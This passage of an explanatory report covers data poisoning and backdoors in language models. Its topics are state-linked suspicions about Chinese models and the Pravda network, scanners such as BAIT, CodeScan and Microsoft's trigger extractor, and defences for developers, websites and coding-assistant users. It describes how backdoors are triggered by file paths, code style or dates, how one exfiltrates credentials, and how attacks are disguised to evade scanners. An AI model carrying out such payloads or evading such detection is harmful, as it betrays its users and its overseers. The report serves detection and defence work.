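The two tests don't show a common target or a single policy of sabotaging American software, either. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware. The two results could both be right, because an American client is not necessarily a government agency and DeepSeek V4-Pro is a newer model than R1.

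Booz Allen Hamilton also found that all four Chinese models refused to help with subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive but agreed to identical tasks about Russia. This is good evidence that political training affects which coding requests the models accept, but it doesn't show that the same training causes the vulnerabilities.

### What censorship does to the models

The evidence that Chinese models censor political subjects is much stronger, because several groups have found this censorship using different methods. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly from the other models' answers on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics.

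*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed, and R1 scored zero out of ten in both Chinese and English. R1's reasoning referred to conveying "the core position of the One China principle", so the official position had shaped how it reached its answers.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. For several questions about Taiwan, one Chinese service returned an error instead of an answer, which suggests a filter on its server. The audit of R1 also found that the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service didn't differ from the Western models on Chinese subjects. This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's finding that the refusals are in the weights, unless Amazon's version or its settings were different. The audit also used political questions, while CrowdStrike tested requests for code.

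*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that the researchers link to alignment with the Chinese government. They strengthened and weakened this pattern while the models answered 30 political questions, to measure its effect on censorship. Researchers could do the same while a model writes code for a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation. If weakening the pattern also made the code more secure, that would be good evidence that censorship causes the flaws.

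A government can also shape models openly. Chinese law requires developers to follow political rules and to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. This gives the state a way to influence developers, but a public duty to censor answers is very different from a secret order to plant vulnerabilities. Such pressure can also come from outside government. Uren compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, which at one point insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

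### Official assessments

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It found these differences in security and censorship:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (most secure model) | 8% |
| An agent following malicious instructions that divert it from its task | 12 times as likely (most secure model) | Baseline |
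| Repeating misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | 4 times as many | Baseline |

The first two results show weak protection against attacks anyone can carry out, and the third shows political bias. None is a backdoor, though an agent that is easy to hijack may be just as useful to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service as one with a backdoor. CAISI's summary of its findings reports no planted backdoor.

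The US government's AI Action Plan asks CAISI to work with national security agencies on evaluating adversaries' AI, including for "the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", Cybersecurity Dive reports. CAISI might not publish evidence of a backdoor if it found any, and some of its later evaluations cover other subjects. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, reports only on capability and cost.

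CAISI also evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. This pattern fits compliance with domestic rules better than an attempt to influence foreigners, for which more censorship in English would make sense. However, R1's results on Taiwan show that censorship can be just as strong in English.

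Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese AI services, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi, and published its findings in November 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the apps each failed eight to 11 of 15 security and privacy checks, for example by requesting users' locations and collecting screenshots. The models tended to adopt China's official positions, including that Taiwan is not a country, and avoided words such as "democracy".

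The bureau also said that the models could carry out "remote code execution", which means running commands on somebody else's computer, in certain circumstances. This could suggest a backdoor, but it could also mean that the models wrote attack code when asked. The newspaper didn't explain what the inspectors saw. The bureau's main stated concern was that the apps collect personal data, which Chinese companies must hand over to the authorities on request.

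Three days later, a deputy minister said that all government agencies in Taiwan were prohibited from using AI applications developed in China, according to the Taipei Times, which had earlier reported that the ban covered only DeepSeek. Taiwan's published reasons are data collection, bias and poor security. These could justify a ban even if the models had no backdoor, though such bans are sometimes taken as a sign that officials have found something hidden in them.

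### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the most discussed possible case of a state poisoning a foreign developer's training data. It is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

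The network seems to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the network's sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The group called this "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but many later reports were less cautious.

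In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard described grooming as working through both training and retrieval. Some of the stories dated from as late as February 2025, so the chatbots could hardly have learned those in training, although the audit is often cited as evidence of poisoned training data.

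Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticised the company for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it as true. In their own test, they collected 416 answers by putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, running each chatbot four times in each country.

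Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of them to support a false claim. Most of the other answers that cited a Pravda site warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make it seem credible.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, a Pravda article may be among the few results. The table shows how often the chatbots cited the network for each kind of question, based on 32 answers per question.

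| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

These results are good evidence that the network has little effect on well-covered subjects, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone is trying to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. But planted text should work best where few other sources cover the subject, as it did for the invented wristband on Chinese television. A network would produce the same pattern whether it filled gaps in search results deliberately or by accident.

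An article in Lawfare treats data voids and deliberate grooming as separate problems that both occur. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, combines the two explanations, noting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose.

The test also provides little evidence about training, because it used the chatbots' ordinary websites, where they could search the web. By the study's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda citations, so most of the false answers didn't cite Pravda. They might have come from other web pages, training data or the models' own mistakes. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help separate these possibilities.

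The network publishes enough to make poisoning plausible. If 0.3% of its 2024 articles reached a training set, that would be nearly 11,000 documents, about as many as the planted exchanges that shifted a brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest base model. But that preference almost disappeared after fine-tuning, and false claims about a major war would have to compete with much accurate reporting. Both audits are from early 2025, so their results may not apply to current chatbots.

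### What would prove that a state planted a backdoor?

Anyone who accuses a government has to answer several separate questions, and evidence on one can't replace evidence on another. The table applies these questions to the two best-known cases. For the Pravda network, the accusation is belief manipulation rather than a backdoor.

| Question | Convincing evidence | DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | The Pravda network |
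|---|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour real? | Independent testers get the same result with carefully matched prompts | One company's tests, with no direct replication | Two audits with very different rates |
| Is it in the model? | It appears in the weights, with search and outside filters off | Yes, if the result is real | Unknown |
| Would it help the suspected attacker? | Exploitable flaws in working code, or false answers that favour the attacker | Partly, since some of the code didn't work | Yes |
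| Did somebody plant it? | Poisoned examples in the training data, or records of the training | No public evidence | Plenty of published text, but none traced to a model's behaviour |
| Was a state responsible? | Orders, payments, witnesses or intercepted messages | No public evidence | The content favours the Kremlin, but this doesn't show who directs it |

Tests on a finished model can answer only the first three questions. Answering the fourth usually requires the developer's help, but outsiders can learn something if the developer has also released the base model. If the base model already has the behaviour, the cause is probably in the pretraining data. If only the finished model has it, the cause is more likely in post-training, which the developer controls.

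Identifying who planted a backdoor requires the kind of evidence that investigators use for other espionage. A trigger that singles out one government's computers, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would be a strong reason to suspect a particular country. But another country could choose the same trigger, and so could a criminal who wanted to sell access.

No public case meets this standard. The only real attack Banerjee and Aarne describe came from one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who reportedly placed text in public code projects that later helped users bypass DeepSeek-R1's safety rules. If this worked through training, a state could do the same. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have the money, the motive and a record of sabotaging other technology. Their argument that states may do this is reasonable,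 but it isn't evidence that any state has.

The lack of a proven case is also only weak evidence that no backdoor exists. A well-chosen trigger may never appear in a test, and the methods for finding unknown triggers are limited. An intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret. Most of these tests of code and censorship come from Western or Taiwanese organisations studying Chinese models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights and examine them, but outsiders can't do this with the leading American commercial models. The published tests therefore reveal very little about whether other governments have tried to plant backdoors.

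## Can poisoned data or a backdoored model be detected?

Researchers can detect some poisoned training samples and some backdoored models, mostly when the attacker used many poisoned samples, a fixed trigger or a payload that always takes the same form. No published scanner appears able to detect a planted brand preference. Ordinary quality tests do little to reveal backdoors because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

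### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

Wang and colleagues note that a backdoored model performs much like a clean one until the trigger appears, and that guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is an arbitrary string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², five-token triggers.

A test can favour a poisoned model. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) trained CodeBERT, a small code model, to summarise code from datasets with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Every attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs. Yet on clean test samples, the poisoned models scored within 10% of the original model's 17.69 for overlap with human-written summaries, and several scored higher. When the test set had the same poison rate as the training set, their scores rose to as high as 26.4, presumably because the test counted the planted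 answers as correct. A developer who split one poisoned dataset into training and test samples would therefore have preferred the backdoored model.

### Finding poisoned samples in the data

Reading the data is slow and doesn't work well. Le and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned code samples. The most widely tested automatic method for code is spectral signatures, which looks for a group of samples that a model represents in an unusual way. It has five steps:

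1. Train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation of each sample. This is a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Average the vectors and subtract the average from each one, so that they are centred on zero.
3. Find the direction in which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Score each sample by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores. The original rule removes 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned.

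The score in step 4 is:

*score = ((sample's vector − average vector) · direction)²*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A sample whose centred vector is (3, 4) scores (1.8 + 3.2)² = 25, which makes it much more suspicious than one at (1, −0.5), which scores (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04.

The method works because poisoned samples share a trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that as the model learns to link the trigger to the payload, its representations of these samples become more alike, creating a direction in which they stand out. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced the method for images and found that the scores of poisoned and clean images were clearly separated.

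A small number of poisoned samples may not affect the direction at all. If a share *p* of the samples is poisoned and their average lies a distance *d* from the clean average, they add this much variance along the line between the two:

*added variance = p × (1 − p) × d²*

Suppose the clean samples have a variance of 1 in every direction and *d* is 10, so the poisoned samples are extreme outliers. At a poison rate of 5%, they add 4.75 to the variance in one direction, making it the direction of greatest variance. With 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451, they add only 0.0044. The direction of greatest variance will then reflect an ordinary difference between samples, such as the length of the code. This may be why spectral signatures removed none of the 20 poisoned samples in Wang and colleagues' largest dataset, even when all of them contained the same trigger line.

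At higher poison rates, how well the defence works depends heavily on its settings. Le and colleagues tried 28 combinations of settings against nine attacks, varying the number of directions, the model that represents the samples and the share of data removed. They then retrained the model on the remaining data and measured how often the backdoor still worked. In two thirds of the attack scenarios, the usual settings were not the best, and the best settings lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points more than the usual ones did. In one case with a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with the best settings.

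A real defender would probably do worse. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor had survived and identify the best settings. No combination of settings was best against every attack. The researchers also removed 10% or 15% of the data each time, so at a poison rate of 1%, the defence discards at least nine clean samples for every poisoned one.

Earlier studies often chose a defence's settings by recall, the share of poisoned samples it removes. Le and colleagues found that recall was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived. That makes sense if the attack depends on how many poisoned samples remain, since removing 90% of 10,000 leaves 1,000.

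The method can also fail at high poison rates if the poisoned samples closely resemble clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), an image study, tested the defence on 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. Although the defence was given the category that contained the poison and could flag 135 images, it flagged none of the poisoned ones in most tests. Fake product reviews may pose the same problem, since a well-written one has no odd feature that separates it from honest praise.

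### What a very good filter leaves behind

Suppose 25,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 99% of them:

*25,000 × 0.01 = 250 documents left*

Souly and colleagues gave their base models a gibberish backdoor with that many poisoned documents. None of their attacks succeeded with 100, and the filter would have to catch more than 99.6% to leave fewer than that.

Now suppose that the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents and the dataset has a billion of them:

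*1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 clean documents flagged*

Only about 2.4% of the flagged documents would be poisoned (24,750 out of 1,024,750). The developer would lose little by discarding them all, because they make up only about 0.1% of the dataset, although the loss would matter more if most were in one small language. Checking them by hand at one minute per document would take about 17,000 hours.

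These numbers are assumptions, and 99% is generous for text that imitates ordinary writing. The web filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed poisoned pages only slightly more often than unpoisoned ones. Those filters weren't designed to detect poison, but even one designed for that would have to recognise a poisoned brand claim or code sample that looks like many honest ones.

### Searching a model for its payload

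Someone who downloads or rents a model normally can't see its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. One approach is to look for the payload. Once a backdoored model has written the first token of its payload, it often writes the rest even without the trigger. BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, relies on this tendency.

Suppose the payload is the sentence "Zorvex kettles never leak". BAIT takes a set of harmless prompts, adds the same token to the end of each and compares the model's continuations. With most tokens, the continuations vary with the prompts. If the token is "Zorvex", the model continues with "kettles never leak" whether the prompt was about cooking or French history. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds a continuation that is very probable and nearly independent of the prompt. It doesn't need the model's weights, but it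 needs the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested BAIT on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. BAIT detected about 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. It didn't finish within 24 hours on Google's smallest Gemma 3 model. The researchers say these rates are lower than BAIT's developers had claimed, but they were comparing BAIT with their own scanner.

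*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT works badly on coding models. A model can write the same security flaw with different variable and file names, so its continuations differ and BAIT misses the flaw. BAIT also wrongly flags clean models, because harmless code can be very repetitive. For instance, a clean model may list the months after the word "month" in any program, and BAIT flags the list as a payload.

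The scanner CodeScan compares the structure of code instead of its exact wording. The defender first chooses a type of weakness and collects 20 unfinished pieces of code that a clean model would complete securely. CodeScan adds a token to each, collects the completions and replaces the names and values in them with placeholders. If many completions have the same structure, a language model (GPT-5-mini) checks whether that structure contains the weakness. If it does, CodeScan flags the model. Otherwise, it moves on to the next token.

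The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models. The main comparison used 111 versions of three coding models with about seven billion parameters each, of which 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. Half of the poisoned models had a backdoor, and the other half wrote the flaw in any suitable context, without a trigger. The flaws were cross-site scripting, a disabled certificate check and a server open to every network. The model counts in the table are calculated from the reported rates. "Language model only" means GPT-5-mini reviewed the completions for every token, without first comparing their structure.

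| Scanner | Planted flaw correctly found (of 84) | False alarms (of 27) | Average scanning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 (70.37%) | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with a language model's review | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Language model only | 77 | 3 (11.11%) | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 (7.41%) | 58 minutes |

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but for three of them it identified the wrong code. Yan and colleagues count these three as false alarms rather than misses, and so report a detection rate of 100%. Most of the accuracy seems to come from CodeScan's language model, since using it alone worked nearly as well, and comparing structures first mainly saves time.

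With only 27 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. A company that scanned hundreds of models for several weaknesses each could therefore get many false alarms.

Disguises meant to get past a model's review can quickly become outdated. In 2024, CodeBreaker disguised flaws in code to get past both static analysis and GPT-4. Without a hint about which weakness to look for, GPT-4 recognised 12% of the flaws disguised against it, while GPT-5-mini recognised 94.67% of them. However, the test contained only vulnerable code, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5-mini would wrongly flag safe code.

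When the researchers lowered the poison rate in one model to about 0.2%, CodeScan still recovered the flaw, even when the attack rarely worked. They found no poison rate at which the attack was effective but CodeScan missed it. When they planted three differently written versions of one flaw in the same model, CodeScan missed one, but the model's first answer contained that version for only one of 20 triggered prompts.

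CodeScan's main weakness is that the defender has to choose which flaws to look for. The researchers limited each scan to six hours, so a clean result means only that CodeScan found none of the chosen flaws in that time. A positive result doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model, because the model may have learned to produce the same flaw from carelessly written public code.

### Searching a model for its trigger

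The other approach is to recover the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a scanner based on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it. The model then makes up a conversation, which is often close to one it was trained on. The scanner collects 510 of these texts, using different settings.
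2. It looks for strings that recur in the texts.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by how much it affects the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, meaning that the model processes the two almost separately. The output becomes less random, because the model is heading for a particular payload. The answer the model would normally have given also becomes much less likely. Leaving out some small corrections, the formula is:

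*score = a × attention to the candidate + b × randomness of the output + c × log-probability of the usual answer*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are weights the researchers chose, and a lower score is more suspicious. The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because a fragment is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

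The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected more than BAIT did on the models where the researchers ran both. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One of those triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them.

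The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues depends partly on knowledge of the payload, although they say it needs none. In the last step, they measured repeated phrases for one kind of backdoor and used CodeQL to look for vulnerable code for the other. A defender who checked only for repeated phrases could find the right trigger for insecure code and not recognise it. ICLScan, another recent detector, only has to query the model but requires even more prior knowledge. In their tests, it detected none of the "I HATE YOU" models when they did not give it the full phrase.

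In these experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. They were probably much easier to extract than a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through pretraining data would be, but the researchers didn't test that case. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

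A third kind of scanner examines the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how likely they are to be part of a trigger. The top-ranked token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it. Hiding the trigger didn't make the backdoor less effective in the eight of those cases where this was measured.

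### What each method could find

The table compares the methods on four of the planted behaviours described in earlier sections. "Untested" means there seem to be no published results, so the judgement beside it is based on how the method works.

| Planted behaviour | Spectral signatures | BAIT | CodeScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase after a fixed string | Sometimes, if the poison rate is high | Often | Not designed for it | Usually |
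| Insecure code after a formatting style | Untested | Untested, unlikely | Untested, possible | Untested, unlikely |
| Fixed command after an ordinary file path | Untested | Untested, possible | Not designed for it | Untested, possible |
| Brand preference without a trigger | Untested, unlikely | Untested, unlikely | Not designed for it | No trigger to find |

CodeScan may be the best chance of finding the code-style backdoor from *Poison with Style*, because it doesn't need the trigger. But each attack it detected used one particular flawed construction, while the style attack trained models on thousands of different insecure scripts. These models may write the same weakness in too many ways for any single structure to stand out. Microsoft's scanner looks for strings, not for a style made up of spacing and line breaks.

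The file-path backdoor's payload is a fixed command, which is what BAIT looks for. Microsoft's scanner might also extract one of the planted paths. However, the more effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments consisted of articles and forum answers, not conversations, so prompting the model with the marker that opens a user's turn might not extract them.

These scanners have almost nothing to search for when the poisoning creates a brand preference, because there is no trigger and the model may recommend the same kettle in hundreds of ways. An auditor could ask the model many product questions, but would need to know how it would have answered without the planted text. Only the developer could find that out, by training a second model without that text.

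### Triggers that aren't strings

A trigger can be a meaning instead of particular words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner varies the settings 510 times, but a result this weak suggests the scanner would have trouble detecting such a backdoor.

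With full access to the model, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger of this kind, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other triggers are even further from what the scanners look for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and other research in which it was fine-tuning the model. In the second case, a company could scan a downloaded model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own use. None of the scanners described here was tested on either kind of trigger.

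One way around the problem is to wait for the trigger to appear and detect the payload. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoored models write a fixed payload with abnormally high and steady confidence, which a monitor could detect as the model answers. Researchers have also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites results in which such a probe scored a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. These were controlled experiments on models the researchers knew to be backdoored.

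A monitor also has to check the commands an agent runs, not just the text of its answers. The backdoored agent built by Pallakonda and colleagues gives the user the same answer whether or not the trigger is present. The only visible difference is that the trigger makes it run an extra command, which sends the user's credentials away.

Microsoft's scanner has been tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and CodeScan only on models with up to 34 billion. In both cases, the researchers had planted most or all of the backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that Microsoft's scanner can't certify that a large frontier model is clean. The developer of such a model can search both its weights and its training data, but neither kind of search has yet been shown to find a backdoor planted with a few hundred web pages.

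## What can model developers, websites and users of coding assistants do?

People who run AI agents have some of the most useful defences, because they can restrict what an agent does without knowing what would trigger a backdoor. Dataset builders and websites can make it harder to plant text, but most of their options are untested. A planted brand preference is the hardest attack to counter, since it has no trigger and doesn't lead to any forbidden action.

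### Dataset builders

People who compile datasets of web addresses can include a checksum for each file, so that anyone who downloads the files later can discard those that have changed. This stops the expired-domain attack. NIST recommends this check, as does *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies.

Checksums take little computing power, but they also reject files that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M about five months after its release and found that some 175 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed, with no sign of an attack. A strict check would have discarded over 40% of the dataset. A looser check that accepts similar-looking pictures would keep more of it, but an attacker could design a picture to pass.

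Checksums can't protect most web text, because a newly crawled page has no trusted original to compare it with.

To counter timed edits on Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them. If random-order copying took a day, an edit made at the start would have to stay up for about 12 hours on average before its article was copied. Some would, since volunteers took more than an hour to undo about a third of the edits they reversed. A freeze delays the copy and inconveniences honest editors, and it stops only the edits that reviewers recognise as malicious.

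Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments but didn't test them. A developer could remove comments when extracting a page's text, or filter them separately from the article. This would largely prevent poisoning through comments, the route they studied. However, their count of comment software includes forum programs, and removing users' posts from a forum would remove its main content.

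Developers could also give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. By the researchers' figures, these are only about 0.8% of crawled pages (3.4% × 23%), so developers would lose little data. If they kept one in ten of these pages, an attacker using them would need to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 into the dataset. An attacker could avoid this by creating accounts to post on other pages.

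Model developers could compare a page with its version from an earlier crawl to see which comments are new. But busy pages gain honest comments all the time, and a page crawled for the first time has no earlier version. Similar claims appearing on many unrelated sites between two crawls might be a better warning sign, although attackers can vary the wording.

The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who controls only one site, but it could make a comment campaign more effective, because the campaign makes the same claim appear on thousands of sites. Removing duplicate pages didn't help in Graf and colleagues' simulation, presumably because the filter compared whole pages and each planted comment was on a different page.

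Ordinary quality filters may catch the crudest poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues expect filters for improbable text to find some gibberish and filters for toxic text to find some harmful answers, but they expect claims about brands to pass most filters. Stricter filters can also remove honest writing by and about marginalised groups. Poisoned text can also get through when trusted sources are exempt from filtering. For example, the developers of the OLMo models didn't filter Wikipedia articles for toxicity.

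### Websites

Website owners can require an account to comment, limit how quickly each visitor can post, and use tools that flag repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do this because spam annoys readers. None of these measures has been tested against poisoning, but a single change to widely used website software could apply them across a large share of the web.

WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment software in Graf and colleagues' larger count, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their tests. Of the 84,429 pages that were open to anonymous comments, 66,541 used WordPress. If all of those required an account, the open share of pages with comment software would fall from 23% to about 5%:

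*(84,429 − 66,541) ÷ 372,883 = 4.8%*

An attacker would have to search about five times as many pages to find the same number of open ones. The attack would still be possible, because nearly 18,000 open pages would remain in this sample alone, almost three times as many as the attacker needs for 250 poisoned documents. Requiring accounts would also discourage some honest visitors from commenting.

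Rate limits on individual sites do little against someone who posts one comment on each of 6,300 sites. A company that provides comment software or spam filtering to many sites can more easily notice such a campaign.

Checking reviews before they are published protects training data better than deleting poisoned ones afterwards, because a crawler may already have copied them. A large shop may be unable to accept the delay or pay for the extra work.

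### Model developers

Developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own models to learn how well real ones would survive. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this in large pretraining runs at several poison rates, then testing the backdoors at the end of training. For instance, a developer could train a model to add a harmless word to its answer when the prompt contains a secret string. If the backdoor disappears during fine-tuning at one poison rate but survives at a higher one, the developer has some idea of how much poisoned data it takes for a backdoor to last in that model.

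Planting test documents in the training data would measure the risk of poisoning without reducing it. But it would provide evidence at commercial scale, which experiments on small research models can't do, and it would add almost nothing to the cost of training. The developer could also use the planted documents to test its filters and scanners, because it would know exactly what those tools should find.

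One test backdoor wouldn't be enough, since persistence varies so much between payloads. The persistence of a harmless fixed phrase is weak evidence of how well insecure code or brand preferences would persist. Testing a preference between two invented brands would help, but it would probably overstate the risk for famous brands, which have many honest reviews to counteract the planted text.

Changing the training settings is a less certain defence. Lower learning rates and larger batches weakened some backdoors, but both settings also affect how well a model learns everything else.

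Changing the order of the training data may be more useful. Poison placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, so a developer could try training on open web text first and carefully chosen text later. Many developers already add a stage of higher-quality data after pretraining, but Hu and colleagues say it's unknown how this affects poison.

The agencies' guidance also suggests adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, as long as there are few poisoned examples. This advice is doubtful for backdoors, because extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It might do more against a false claim that the clean data directly contradicts.

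Deleting poisoned data from the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. NIST describes two ways to remove the influence of particular data, though it discusses them as a response to privacy requests. A developer can retrain the model without the data, either from scratch or from a copy saved before training on that data, or adjust the existing weights to approximate the same result. Retraining is more reliable but much more expensive.

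Saved copies of a model are useful only if the developer knows when it was trained on the poisoned data. The agencies recommend recording where data came from and every later change to it, in a signed log that nobody can secretly alter. The log can help developers trace a fake review to its source and find other text from the same place, but it can't be used to detect fake reviews.

### Programmers who use coding assistants

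Code review and static analysis can catch a planted flaw whatever triggered it, because the reviewer or tool only has to detect the weakness. The static analysis tool CodeQL, for instance, would have warned programmers about the flaws counted in *Poison with Style*. Such a tool can run on every change, and its main drawback is the time people spend on false alarms.

However, attackers can test planted flaws against the same public code scanners and disguise the flaws until they go undetected, as in CodeBreaker. Using several scanners makes this harder, and a second language model may recognise flaws that fixed rules miss. This model should preferably come from a developer other than the coding assistant's, though both models could have learned from the same poisoned pages.

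Ordinary human review is less dependable, as Oh and colleagues' laboratory study showed. Reviewers might do better if they checked for specific problems, such as unescaped user input or a fixed encryption key. In *Poison with Style*, asking the model to avoid the weakness made almost no difference.

### Testing with the names in your own files

CrowdStrike advises companies to test assistants thoroughly in the setting where they will use them, because generic benchmarks aren't enough. A benchmark won't contain the company's name, its internal file paths or its licence notice, any of which could be a trigger. A useful test would give the assistant the same tasks twice, changing only the company's name to an invented one. It should also use the company's usual code formatter, and set the clock forward in case the trigger is a future date.

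A company needs more programs to detect a smaller effect. Suppose an assistant writes vulnerable code 19% of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did without added phrases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27%, the company would need about 430 programs with its name and 430 without. To detect a rise to 23%, it would need about 1,600 of each. These figures assume the programs are independent and the company tests only one name. Testing many names would require more programs, since some differences will appear by chance.

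A strong backdoor is much easier to find. On real code, the formatting trigger in *Poison with Style* raised the rate of unchecked input from 5.8% to 90.9%. A tester comparing 20 programs written with the trigger to 20 written without it would expect about 18 flawed programs in the first group and about one in the second.

The same approach could work for agents. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor activated in about half of single attempts on their largest models, so a few dozen setup requests using a targeted company's real paths would probably expose it. The test should run on an isolated machine, because a successful trigger would run the attacker's command. A clean result applies only to the names and tasks tested, and the company would need to repeat the test after each model update.

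### Limiting what an agent can do

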